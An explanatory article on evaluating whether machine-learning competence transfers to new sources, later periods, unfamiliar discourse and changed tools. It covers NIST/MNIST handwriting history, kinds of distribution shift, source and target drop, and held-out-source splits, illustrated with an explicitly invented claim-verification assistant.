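# Testing whether learned competence transfers to new sources, later periods, unfamiliar discourse and changed tools

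## What it means for competence to transfer

In machine learning, transfer means that a skill learned in training still works under conditions absent from that training. A spam filter trained on office e-mail shows transfer if it also works on text messages, but not if it works only on more office e-mail. The distinction matters because a system can score well on one body of data without having acquired competence, the ability to get a task right wherever the task itself stays the same. It may instead have learned regularities that happen to accompany the right answers in that data. We can't tell from the score which of the two it has learned.

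Developers usually test a system by shuffling a dataset, training on most of it and scoring the system on the rest, which does not show whether competence transfers. This method assumes exchangeability, which *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) explains as the assumption that all samples are independent draws from one distribution. A distribution gives the probability of meeting each possible pair of an input x and a right answer y under some way of gathering data. Let P be the distribution behind the dataset and R(P) the system's average error over pairs drawn from P. If the assumption holds, the error on the held-back data is an unbiased estimate of R(P), meaning that it is correct on average. It guarantees nothing about R(Q), the average error under a second distribution Q, because the estimate uses no pairs drawn from Q.

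Randomly splitting a dataset puts the same patterns in the training and test portions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In some popular datasets, negation words are disproportionately common in sentences that contradict their partner, and models learned to answer from the second sentence without using the first. Suppose such a cue gives the right answer for 80% of the pairs. A model with no other skill then scores about 80% on any random test portion, and 50% on a balanced two-answer dataset where the cue is uninformative. A larger random test portion would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

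### The NIST handwriting competition

In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Census Bureau held a competition in reading handwritten characters. Participants received more than 300,000 images of single characters for training, and later about 85,000 for testing. According to Thomas and colleagues, systems with less than 1% error on validation data from the training distribution did substantially worse on the official test. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that many competitors were distressed. NIST then explained that paid census workers had written the training characters, while high-school students had written the test characters.

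*The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992), NIST's own account, measures the gap for digits with one fixed classifier. After training on 450 census workers, the classifier misread 1.7% of the digits by other census workers and 6.8% of the students' digits. After training on 450 students, it misread 3.8% of the digits by other students and 3.5% of the census workers' digits. Transfer therefore depends on direction, and here the students' handwriting covered most of the variation in the census workers' handwriting, but not the reverse. The students' digits were also harder whichever group the classifier was trained on, so failed transfer explains only part of the rise from 1.7% to 6.8%. Separating the two effects requires a suitable comparison model.

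The two sets differed in more than their writers, because NIST used different programs to cut characters out of the census workers' forms and the students' forms. The program used on the census workers' forms failed on a much larger share of characters. If it failed mostly on the difficult ones, it made the training set cleaner than the census workers' actual handwriting.

LeCun and colleagues later rebuilt the data into MNIST, for decades the standard benchmark for digit recognition. They put the digits of 250 students into the new training set and those of the other 250 into the new test set, then filled up both sets with census workers' digits. No writer appears in both sets, so MNIST tests on new writers, but not on a new population. They rebuilt the data mainly because their methods for matching the number of free parameters in a classifier to its training data assume that training and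 test data share a distribution. This design makes sense for comparing learning algorithms.

The original test was more informative for the Census Bureau's purpose. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general population filling in a census form, and they advised buyers to test any system on data from their own application. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, reports that researchers have reached 99.87% accuracy on the MNIST test set. This figure measures accuracy on further digits from the same two groups of people who supplied the training digits.

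### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution can be factored as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y). Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and the bar means "given". The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y | x). The students crossed their sevens far more often than the census workers did, but a crossed seven is a seven in both groups. A classifier trained on few crossed sevens may misclassify them. Kodak submitted two versions of its system to the competition, identical except that one had crossed sevens added to its training data. That version had an error of 4.1%, compared with 4.7% for the other.

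**Label shift** changes how often each label occurs, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y). Wagstaff assembled US postal codes from the NIST digits, using one writer's digits for each code. In those codes, 4 is one of the most common digits and 9 is rare, whereas 9 is one of the most common digits in MNIST. Each digit looks the same as before, but the best guess for an ambiguous mark can change. For example, a 9 might produce a certain mark one and a half times as often as a 4 does. If the two digits are equally common, 9 is the better guess, with a probability of 60%. If 4s are three times as common as 9s, the probability of a 9 drops to one third, so 4 is the better guess.

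Such a shift can improve a system's results as well as worsen them. One of Wagstaff's classifiers misread 2.07% of single MNIST digits. If errors were independent and equally likely at every position, it would misread about 9.9% of five-digit codes. It actually misread 7.0%, and Wagstaff says the different digit frequencies likely contributed to the gap.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), the answer that belongs to a given input. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learner can be robust to arbitrary concept shift. A low score after such a shift is therefore not necessarily evidence against the system's competence. Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the input contains. If each review names its product,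 "it doesn't run" together with "mascara" has the same right answer throughout, and the change from software to mascara reviews is a covariate shift.

The distinction between those two is less sharp than the formulas suggest. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that a change in p(y | x) is ill-defined where the training and test inputs do not overlap, because an input that could never occur in training has no old answer to compare with the new one. Long texts almost never recur word for word, so an evaluator has to ask a more practical question, such as whether the same judges, with the same written instructions, would have applied the same standard to the new material.

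Authors also use these names differently. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses "label shift" as above, to mean changed answer frequencies, while Hupkes and colleagues use it to mean concept shift.

### An invented assistant and the GenBench taxonomy

Consider a hypothetical assistant that judges whether a cited document supports a claim. All the numbers about it are invented too. Its makers fine-tuned, or further trained, a general language model (the base model) on 12,000 claim-document pairs, each labeled "supported" or "not supported". The documents are edited news articles that 12 publishers issued between 2019 and 2024, and the assistant had one search tool. In a typical pair, the claim is that a city cut its library budget by a tenth, and the article gives the budget as 5.0 million one year and 4.5 million the next.

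Competence at this task means finding the evidence in the document and weighing it. But news articles tend to state their main fact in the opening paragraph, so an assistant that compared the claim with only that paragraph would often be right for all 12 publishers. A random split of the 12,000 pairs would reward this shortcut in both training and testing.

The makers specify their data's sources, period, discourse form (the kind of communication a text belongs to) and tool condition (which tools the assistant may call, and how they look and behave). Each can change, and GenBench, a taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues, helps classify the change. They derived its five axes from a review of 449 papers on generalisation in language processing.

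| Axis | Main values | Place of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: why run the test | practical (where can the model be used?); cognitive (does it generalise as people do?); intrinsic (did it learn the intended task?); fairness | practical and intrinsic for all four |
| Generalisation type | compositional (new combinations of known parts); structural (new grammatical forms); across tasks; across languages; across domains; robustness to accidental cues in the data | new sources: domain or robustness; later periods and unfamiliar discourse: domain; changed tools: no exact place, robustness nearest |
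| Shift type | covariate; label (here called concept shift); full (both at once); assumed (nobody has verified a shift) | mostly covariate; full where the standard for "supported" changes as well |
| Shift source: where the difference comes from | naturally occurring; natural data split artificially; one side generated; both sides generated | sources, periods and discourse: naturally occurring; tools: usually generated |
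| Shift locus: between which stages | training and test; fine-tuning and its test; pretraining and further training; pretraining and test | fine-tuning and its test; often pretraining and test as well |

None of the six generalisation types in the taxonomy concerns tools, but changes to tools fit the scheme if the input x includes the tool's description and output. A new tool name or a new order of results is then a covariate shift. If the search tool's behaviour changes but its description does not, the same input may require a different next step, which is a concept shift.

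The last axis reveals a weakness in any claim about this assistant. The base model's own training, called pretraining, came before the 12,000 pairs and used far more text, so the pretraining data may well include a publisher outside the 12. When a developer keeps that data closed, researchers can only assume that there is a shift between pretraining and test. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of the benchmark BIG-bench, where some tasks are meant to measure generalisation but the models' training data is not public.

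### Difference and independence

A transfer test must meet two requirements that the terms "unseen" and "held out" do not distinguish. It must differ from the training data in the stated respect. It must also be independent, meaning that its items and answers have not influenced the system's training or its selection over other systems.

A test can be independent of the training data and still use the same kind of material. Suppose the makers commission 1,000 new pairs from 2019–2024 articles by the same 12 publishers, on stories absent from the training data, and withhold them until the assistant is finished. The score would be a fair measure of how well the assistant handles new stories from those publishers, but it would not measure how well it handles articles from a thirteenth.

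The reverse case, where the source is new but the test isn't independent, is easier to overlook. Suppose the makers collect pairs from a thirteenth publisher, keep them out of the fine-tuning, use them to pick the best of 20 versions of the assistant, and then report the winner's score on those same pairs. The source is new to the fine-tuning, but the winner was picked partly because it happened to suit these particular pairs, so its score is likely to be too high. The test also isn't independent if the pretraining data contained the pairs with their answers, or semantic duplicates of them, which are reworded items that teach the same solution.

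The NIST competition met both requirements as far as anyone can tell. The writers were different, and no participant had seen the test images before receiving them, although NIST did not supervise what happened afterwards. The MNIST test set was at first independent and in-distribution, but hundreds of publications then reported results on the same 10,000 images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed 50,000 more test digits that the creators of MNIST had never distributed. A standard network misread 0.82% of the public digits and 1.08% of the undistributed ones, a small gap with slightly overlapping margins of ±0.2 and ±0.1 points. They also found that the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly reliable, so reusing the test set had done limited damage.

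If a test is too similar to the conditions in which the competence was learned, it needs material from elsewhere. A test whose items are not independent of the learning material needs fresh items, which may come from the same new condition. Doubts about independence are a stronger reason to question a good score than a bad one, because exposure to the answers would normally raise a score.

### Four claims the makers might want to make

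With these distinctions, the makers can state the claims they hope are true. Each claim is about changing one condition while the other three stay fixed.

1. **New sources.** The assistant judges support as well in edited news from publishers outside the 12 as in new articles from the 12, for the years 2019 to 2024 and with the same search tool.
2. **Later periods.** It judges support as well in articles that the 12 publishers issued after 2024 as in their articles from 2019 to 2024, again in edited news prose and with the same tool.
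3. **Unfamiliar discourse.** It judges support as well in other forms of communication, such as transcribed interviews, as in edited news, with the publishers, the years and the tool unchanged.
4. **Changed tools.** It judges support as well when the search tool has another name, another output format or occasional failures, on the same kind of articles from the same publishers and years.

None of these claims implies another. The habit of reading only the opening paragraph could keep working when the publisher, year and tool change, but fail on an interview, where the decisive remark may come in the fortieth minute. An assistant that always expects the best search result to come first could pass the tests on new sources, later periods and unfamiliar discourse, but fail the one on changed tools.

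The third claim, transfer to unfamiliar discourse, is the hardest to test without changing anything else. Courts write legal opinions and news publishers do not, so a test on legal opinions changes the source along with the discourse form. The makers can look for interviews that the 12 publishers transcribed between 2019 and 2024, or they can claim only that competence transfers when both change together.

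## Choosing the comparison that shows a loss of transfer

Each of the makers' four claims compares two conditions, but a lower score in one condition doesn't by itself show failed transfer, because the items there may be harder. The assistant correctly judges 84% of new items from the 12 publishers and 71% of 800 items from eight publishers that the makers left out of training. If the 800 items more often require arithmetic or evidence from several paragraphs, any system would do worse on them, including one trained on those eight publishers.

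In the NIST digits, part of the increase in error on a new group of writers came from that group's digits being harder to classify. A classifier trained on census workers' digits had an error of 1.7% on other census workers' digits and 6.8% on students' digits, a difference of 5.1 points. Training on students' digits still left an error of 3.8% on students' digits. So 2.1 of the 5.1 points remain even with training on the right kind of writer, and the other 3.0 come from training on the wrong kind.

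The makers can do the same calculation if they also score the base model and a target-trained model, which is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on data from the new condition. Here, that data would be as many pairs from the eight publishers as the assistant had from the 12, excluding the 800 test items.

| Model | New items from the 12 publishers | 800 items from the eight held-out publishers |
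|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | 58% |
| Assistant | 84% | 71% |
| Target-trained model | not needed | 80% |

### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, label each score with two letters, one for the training data and one for the test data. S is the source domain, where the system learned, and T is the target domain, where it has to work. ("Source" here means the whole training condition, not a single publisher.) They define two drops:

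- source drop = SS − ST
- target drop = TT − ST

SS is the assistant's 84%, ST its 71%, and TT the target-trained model's 80%. The source drop is therefore 13 points and the target drop 9. The remaining 4 points are SS − TT, which Calderon and colleagues call the in-domain difference, and the three quantities always satisfy

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

The makers can attribute 4 points of the 13-point drop to harder items and 9 to a loss of transfer. With 800 items, each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the split is approximate.

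The two drops can have opposite signs. Suppose a model scores 90 in its source domain and 75 in a new domain, where a model trained on that domain would score only 70. The source drop is 15 points, but the target drop is −5. The NIST classifier trained on students' digits shows the reverse. Its error was slightly lower on census workers' digits, at 3.5%, than on other students' digits, so the source drop was negative and suggested no loss. Training on census workers' digits would have cut that error by about half, which makes the target drop 1.8 points.

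To see how often this happens, Calderon and colleagues assembled data for seven language tasks, each divided into several domains with enough labeled data to serve as either source or target, and measured more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models. For fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in over half of the shifts in most tasks, so transfer losses are common. But the size of the source drop mostly reflected the difficulty of the new domain. In five of the seven tasks, the in-domain difference accounted for 75% to 96% of the variance in the source drop. This is partly arithmetic, since the source drop is the sum of the in-domain difference and the target drop, but it still means that the target drop varied comparatively little.

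The clearest exception was aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a system identifies which product features a reviewer mentions and the reviewer's opinion of each. One large model had an average F1 score of 73 within domains and 49 across them. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds. On this task, the in-domain difference accounted for only 27% of the variance, because the models did lose competence.

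Most studies report only the source drop because it needs just two test sets. It overstates the loss when the new items are harder and hides it when they are easier. The overstatement matters most for challenge sets, which researchers build from difficult cases. The two drops are equal when averaged over every pair of domains in both directions, because each domain serves as source and target equally often.

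Measuring a target drop requires enough labeled data from the new condition to train a model, and developers who most need a transfer test often lack that data. The drop also depends on how good the target-trained model is. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) reports a simulation with ideal predictors, computed directly from the target distribution. Their scores are an upper bound for any predictor that uses the same information. These scores changed as the simulated shift grew, because the shift altered the difficulty of the problem. A real target-trained model gives no such bound. If the makers could get only 500 pairs from the eight publishers, it might score 73% instead of 80%, and the target drop would shrink to 2 points even though the assistant had not changed.

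The comparison model's score can also be too high because the model exploits a shortcut of its own. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments that added a spurious cue to medical data and reversed the cue's meaning in the test environment. A model trained on the test environment scored exceptionally high, but it relied completely on the cue and would have transferred very poorly. A system that ignored the cue and used the medical evidence would have a large target drop when compared with that model. If all eight publishers put a bullet-point summary above their articles, the target-trained model may have reached 80% partly by relying on the summary. The makers can check for this by running that model on the 12 original publishers.

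### Gain retained

Neither drop involves the base model, so neither shows how much of the fine-tuning's benefit reached the new publishers. Gain retained, a name coined here and not a standard term, measures this directly:

gain retained = (assistant − base model, in the new condition) ÷ (assistant − base model, in distribution)

For the eight publishers, this is (71 − 58) ÷ (84 − 62), or 13/22, which is 59%. The 13 is the assistant's lead over the base model and equals the source drop only by coincidence. The measure needs no training data from the new condition. The makers only have to run the base model on both tests, with the same instructions and the same rules for reading its answers.

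Those rules matter because a base model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. If it often writes a paragraph where the scorer expects "supported" or "not supported", part of the 22-point gain comes from learning the answer format. That learning carries over to any publisher, so the gain retained overstates how well the model's judgment transfers.

The fraction is also unstable when the in-distribution gain is small. If the base model had scored 80% instead of 62%, the gain would be 4 points, and a one-point change on the new publishers would move the fraction by 25 percentage points. The fraction can also be low because even training on the new material would add little. If the target-trained model had scored only 72%, the gain retained would still be 59%, although the assistant would have achieved 13 of the 14 points that training on those publishers could add. Conversely, an assistant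 that rose from 30% to 52% on some new material would retain its whole gain and still be useless there.

### When there is no target-trained model

Without a target-trained model, the makers need another way to estimate how much harder the new items are. They could ask the same group of people to judge both sets of items without seeing the answers. If these people also score four points lower on the held-out publishers, difficulty is a plausible explanation for about four points of the assistant's drop. But difficulty differs between people and machines. A very long document tires people but may have little effect on a language model's accuracy. The human scores would then overstate the difficulty for the model and hide a real loss of transfer.

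Another way is to compare items of matched difficulty. Suppose three quarters of the items from the 12 publishers involve a single fact and one quarter involve arithmetic, and the assistant scores 88% on the first kind and 72% on the second, or 84% overall. The 800 new items are split equally between the two kinds, and the assistant scores 79% and 63% on them, or 71% overall. If it had kept its old scores on each kind, it would have scored 80% on the new items. The change of mix therefore explains 4 points of the 13-point drop, and lower scores within each kind explain the other 9. The makers should choose the kinds before they look at the assistant's errors, because with enough ways of sorting the items they could explain almost any drop afterwards.

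The base model's scores can also help estimate how much harder the new items are. Its score fell from 62% to 58%, which suggests that they are about 4 points harder for a model without the fine-tuning. Subtracting this from the assistant's 13-point fall leaves 9 points. The subtraction assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which fails when the base model is close to guessing. On a balanced two-answer test, guessing scores about 50%, so a base model at 52% can barely fall, however hard the new items are.

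All three methods require correct answers for the new items. Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy without them, for example from a model's confidence or from how much several models agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes such methods for relying only on the model being evaluated, whose predictions become biased under a shift. It proposes adding a second, more general model as a guide. Labeling a few hundred items is a safer way to support a claim about transfer.

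### Changed inputs or a changed relation between input and answer

Sorting items into kinds is a simple case of the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method divides a drop in performance between changes in the inputs, p(x), and changes in the relation between inputs and answers, p(y | x). It is designed for situations where there is enough labeled data from the new condition to test a model but not to train one.

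The method rests on an overlap condition. An evaluator can compare the old relation with the new one only on inputs that occur in both conditions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the old and new conditions, its frequency in S is proportional to p(x)·q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)), which is high where both are high and zero where either is zero. They then move from the old condition to the new one in three steps:

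1. Keep the old relation and go from the old inputs to the shared ones. Any loss here means that the new condition has more of the hard inputs that the training data already contained.
2. Stay on the shared inputs and switch from the old relation to the new one. Any loss here means that the system does worse on the same inputs.
3. Keep the new relation and go from the shared inputs to the new ones. Any loss here comes from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

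For the two kinds of claim, the formula gives a shared mix of 64% single-fact and 36% arithmetic items. On that mix, the assistant's old scores average 82.3% and its new scores 73.3%. The three steps therefore lower the score by 1.7, 9.0 and 2.3 points, which add up to the source drop. Changed inputs account for 4 of those points and a changed relation for 9. This result agrees with the target drop in the invented data, but it need not in real data.

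Nobody knows the frequency of each possible document, so Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. They weight each old item by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new item by the probability that it is old, after correcting for unequal numbers of items. Items that the classifier can't identify as old or new get the most weight, and items that are obviously one or the other get almost none.

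In one example from Cai and colleagues, a model that predicts employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation, but the cause was that they had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. After they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A large loss in the second step therefore doesn't prove that the standard for a right answer has changed. The assistant's 9-point loss might come from where the eight publishers place their evidence, which the division into single-fact and arithmetic claims doesn't record.

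Two further census experiments show that losses in the other steps can require different remedies. When the training data contained only people up to the age of 25, most of the loss in the general population came from unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, more of the loss fell in the first step, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

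The method doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs that are hard for any model from those that are hard only for this one. For example, older people's employment may be less predictable than that of people who are mostly still in school. Only the retrained model showed that at least 7 points were recoverable, so the target drop remains the more direct evidence when the makers have the resources to measure it.

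The overlap condition is hard to meet with text. A classifier could recognize nearly every article from the eight publishers by its house style, which would leave almost no shared inputs and make the estimates depend on a few unusual articles. Cai and colleagues allow the evaluator to replace x with a coarser description, such as the kind of claim or the features that a network computes internally, but the result then depends on the description chosen. They tested this on satellite images with a network trained to make its internal features for old and new images hard to tell apart. Compared with an ordinary network, less of its loss in performance came from changed inputs and more came from a changed relation, and its accuracy on the new images was no better.

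### Predicting the new score from the old one

All these comparisons require labeled data, and around 2021 researchers had reason to hope that in-distribution scores could replace much of it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly for image classification, and plotted each model's accuracy on a new dataset against its accuracy on the original one. The points usually lay close to a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and tested on a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Changing a model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training changed both accuracies but kept the model on the same line.

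The line showed a predictable loss of accuracy between the two conditions, not equal accuracy in both. Miller and colleagues drew it on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. This stretches distances near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the assistant's 84% becomes 0.99 and its 71% becomes 0.55. If the line through this point had a slope of 1, a version that scored 90% on the 12 publishers would be expected to score 80% on the other eight. Its source drop would be 10 points instead of 13, even though its score on the other eight would be no higher than its in-distribution score predicts.

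Effective robustness corrects for this. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines one model as more robust than another if it scores higher out of distribution when both score the same in distribution. Models rarely have the same in-distribution score, so Liu, Kumar and colleagues trained models on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results. Across 14 language datasets, they found no general way to make models more robust. Larger models were more robust on average in sentiment analysis, but not in question answering or natural language inference. For one pair of sentiment datasets, however, effective robustness fell with model size, because larger models trained on single sentences did better on other sentences but no better on whole paragraphs.

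Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions to the line. Among models that detected tumors in tissue images with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95%, so the in-distribution score did not help in choosing between them. The shift came mainly from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs.

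Later work showed that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance can also be inversely correlated. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases among models that differed only in random seed and length of training. It explains that data contain both robust and spurious features, so a model can improve in-distribution by relying on the spurious ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data and features irrelevant to the task, both common in practice, can together be enough to make the correlation negative.

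High in-distribution accuracy does not guarantee transfer. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers that try to detect malicious requests from a language model's internal states. Their accuracy exceeded 98% in distribution but fell by 15 to 99 points on other data, in some cases to nearly zero. A fall to nearly zero is hard to explain by difficulty alone, since harder items would normally push a two-way classifier towards guessing, not consistently wrong answers.

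If a researcher still wants to use the line, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) suggests checking how well it fits. It also suggests replacing accuracy with the average F1 over all classes when some answers are much more common than others. For example, if 90% of new claims were supported, an assistant that always answered "supported" would be 90% accurate.

### Rankings in temporal extraction

In *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested how well prompted language models pick out time expressions, such as "Monday", and event expressions, such as "announced". They combined six models with seven styles of prompt to make 42 configurations. They ranked these on sentences from news reports and then on changed material, including reworded sentences, whole documents and hospital notes.

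For time expressions, a configuration that was significantly better than another on the news sentences usually stayed significantly better on reworded and longer texts, but did so much less often on hospital notes. For event expressions, the ranking of configurations on hospital notes correlated negatively with their rankings on the other material. The three best configurations on news each had an F1 of 0.82 there, but scored between 0.23 and 0.26 on hospital notes. The two best on hospital notes both scored 0.45 there, and only 0.46 and 0.50 on news.

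The choice of prompt explains some of this. Replacing a written definition of an event with examples from the news data raised the news score of all six models but lowered the hospital score of five, in one case from 0.45 to 0.26. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that prompts with examples generalise most consistently across all the changes taken together, but this does not hold for the change from news to hospital data. A developer who chose the prompt by its news score would usually have chosen the worse one for the hospital.

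However, part of the loss on hospital notes probably comes from a changed relation between input and answer rather than failed transfer. The annotators marked "the floor" and "the hospital" as events, whereas typical events in the news data were words like "said" and "killed". A system can hardly infer this convention from news examples, and the models missed between 67% and 80% of the marked events.

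The results for time expressions are easier to interpret. All six models scored higher on hospital notes than on news when the prompt contained only a written definition, so the notes were not harder for systems that had received no examples. RoBERTa, a smaller model that Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned on the news data, fell from 0.93 on news to 0.69 on the same notes. The comparison with the six models makes this 24-point drop much stronger evidence of failed transfer than it would be alone. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on hospital notes would show how many of those points it could recover.

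## Testing on held-out sources

The comparison between the 12 publishers and the eight others is valid only if nothing from the eight entered the training data under another name. To ensure this, the makers record what produced each pair, group pairs that share an origin, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test.

A claim-document pair has several origins. A publisher issued the document, and a reporter or news agency wrote it. Someone wrote the claim, perhaps from a template, and an annotator chose the label. If the pair came from an existing dataset that was merged into the new one, it also reflects the original dataset's selection rules. The new dataset's makers can record each origin in its own spreadsheet column and then group the pairs by any of them.

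### Three ways to split the same pairs

Suppose each of the 12 publishers supplied 1,000 pairs, with about three claims per article. The makers can split the pairs by item, by article or by publisher.

| Split | What stays together | Score | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| By item | nothing; claims about one article can land on both sides | 90% | the assistant can judge further claims about articles it trained on |
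| By article | all claims about an article | 84% | it can judge claims about new articles from the 12 publishers |
| By publisher | all articles from a publisher | 73% on average | it can judge claims about articles from publishers absent from its fine-tuning |

In all three cases the makers could truthfully report a score on "unseen data". But if they put a random 80% of the pairs into training, each of the other two claims about a test claim's article has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The assistant will therefore have already trained on the article for 96% of the test claims.

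For the publisher split, the makers need to rotate which publisher they leave out, a procedure known as leave-one-source-out. They train 12 models, each on 11 publishers, and test each model on the publisher it lacks. If they left out only one publisher and it was unusually easy, transfer could look complete. In the invented data, the 12 scores run from 61% to 82%. The makers should report this range as well as the average, although 12 scores are a small sample for predicting the result on the next publisher. The final assistant trained on all 12 publishers, so none of these scores measures its performance. The makers tested it on the eight extra publishers, where it scored 71%.

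### How sources leak into one another

Different publishers often print the same text. Suppose a model scores 76% on a left-out publisher, but 400 of that publisher's 1,000 pairs use news-agency articles that other publishers also printed. The model scores 85% on those pairs and 70% on the other 600, and only the 70% is evidence about a new source. The makers have to compare the text of the articles to find such copies, because syndicated articles often carry a new headline and a few local changes.

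Annotators are harder to separate because the same few people often label everything. If one of them marks a claim "supported" whenever its number appears somewhere in the document, a model can learn that habit from 11 publishers and score well on the twelfth. Templates have a similar effect. If the claim writers made every unsupported claim by changing a number in a true sentence, a model that only checks numbers will do well on every publisher.

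When publishers share annotators, merging all groups that share any origin might put all 12 publishers in one group and leave nothing to hold out. The makers can instead ask new annotators to label the test items under the same written instructions. Otherwise, they should limit their claim to new publishers with the same annotators.

When datasets are merged, a held-out source may not be separate from the rest, because many datasets are updates or subsets of others. For the transfer test in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) checked for such relations before choosing 17 of the 52 datasets they had found. Separate labels within a benchmark don't guarantee separate sources either. In *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) report that two task families in the benchmark MetaTool share all of their queries, so a model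 trained on one and tested on the other would see no new queries.

### Learning the mark of a source

Items from the same source share features, such as a house style, a standard phrase or the tint of a scanner. A model can use these features as a shortcut when the mix of right answers differs between sources. Suppose 80% of the pairs from six of the publishers are supported, but only 20% of those from the other six. A model that recognizes the publisher and gives that publisher's more common answer would be right 80% of the time on new articles from the 12, without weighing any evidence. On a new publisher with equal numbers of both answers, it would do no better than guessing.

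In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this problem in chest X-rays. About 34% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.82 on images from a third. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Networks could also identify the hospital system from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers resampled the training images so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, performance no longer fell on images from the third.

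Later benchmarks made tests on held-out sources routine. WILDS, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), contains ten datasets, several of which hold out whole hospitals, reviewers or other groups. One contains the tissue images on which Miller and colleagues found that accuracy at a new hospital varied widely. A standard network averaged 93% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals and 70% at the new one. For text, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled BOSS in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. It has 20 datasets for five tasks, and for each task models train on one dataset and are tested on three others. The team chose these three partly because models did worse on them, so BOSS is useful for finding failures, but its average drop probably overstates the loss on an arbitrary new source.

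The makers can look for a shortcut of this kind by training a simple classifier to identify the publisher from the document. If it succeeds, the documents contain marks that identify their publisher, though the assistant may not be using them. The makers should then check whether the assistant's errors lean towards each publisher's more common answer. If they balance the two answers within every publisher, training no longer rewards the assistant for using those marks to predict the answer.

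### Datasets or arguments?

Argument mining, the task of finding arguments in text, suits this kind of test because it has many datasets by different makers. Feger, Boland and Dietze trained four BERT-type language models on each of 17 datasets and tested each model on all 17. They used 1,700 sentences per dataset, half of them arguments. When training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best macro F1 (F1 averaged over the two classes) averaged 0.79. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the results were below this average and 8% were below 0.5, about what guessing gives on balanced data.

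They also trained on 16 datasets at a time and tested on the seventeenth. Their results also give a target drop, with a model trained on the seventeenth dataset as the target-trained model. The drop averaged 0.12 when the best of the four models was used for each dataset. It was at most 0.04 for four datasets, including transcripts of US presidential debates, but 0.39 for AEC, a collection of online debates. These drops may be too small, because the target-trained models had only about a sixteenth as many training sentences. They also tuned each model on development data from the target dataset, which slightly favors the transferred models.

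To find out what the models relied on, Feger and colleagues removed punctuation, function words and discourse markers such as "because" and "therefore", which made up about half of every sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The remaining words mostly convey the topic, yet in the tests across pairs of datasets, the scores of three of the four models fell by at most 0.02. The score of the fourth, which was pretrained specifically to recognize arguments, fell by 0.05. Topic words were therefore enough for nearly the same score. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the other words when they had them, and some topic words may be legitimate evidence of an argument.

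Part of the loss is a concept shift, because the datasets use different definitions of an argument, so it doesn't all show that models "learn datasets, not arguments", as the paper's subtitle puts it. AEC's labels depend on a handful of markers, such as "so", "if" and "I agree that". A model trained on AEC scored 0.96 on it and at most 0.63 on any other dataset, because it had learned AEC's labeling rule almost perfectly and that rule is wrong elsewhere. Transfer could be good between datasets with similar definitions and genres. A model trained on one set of scientific texts labeled for claims scored 0.82 on another, compared with 0.89 for a model trained on the second set.

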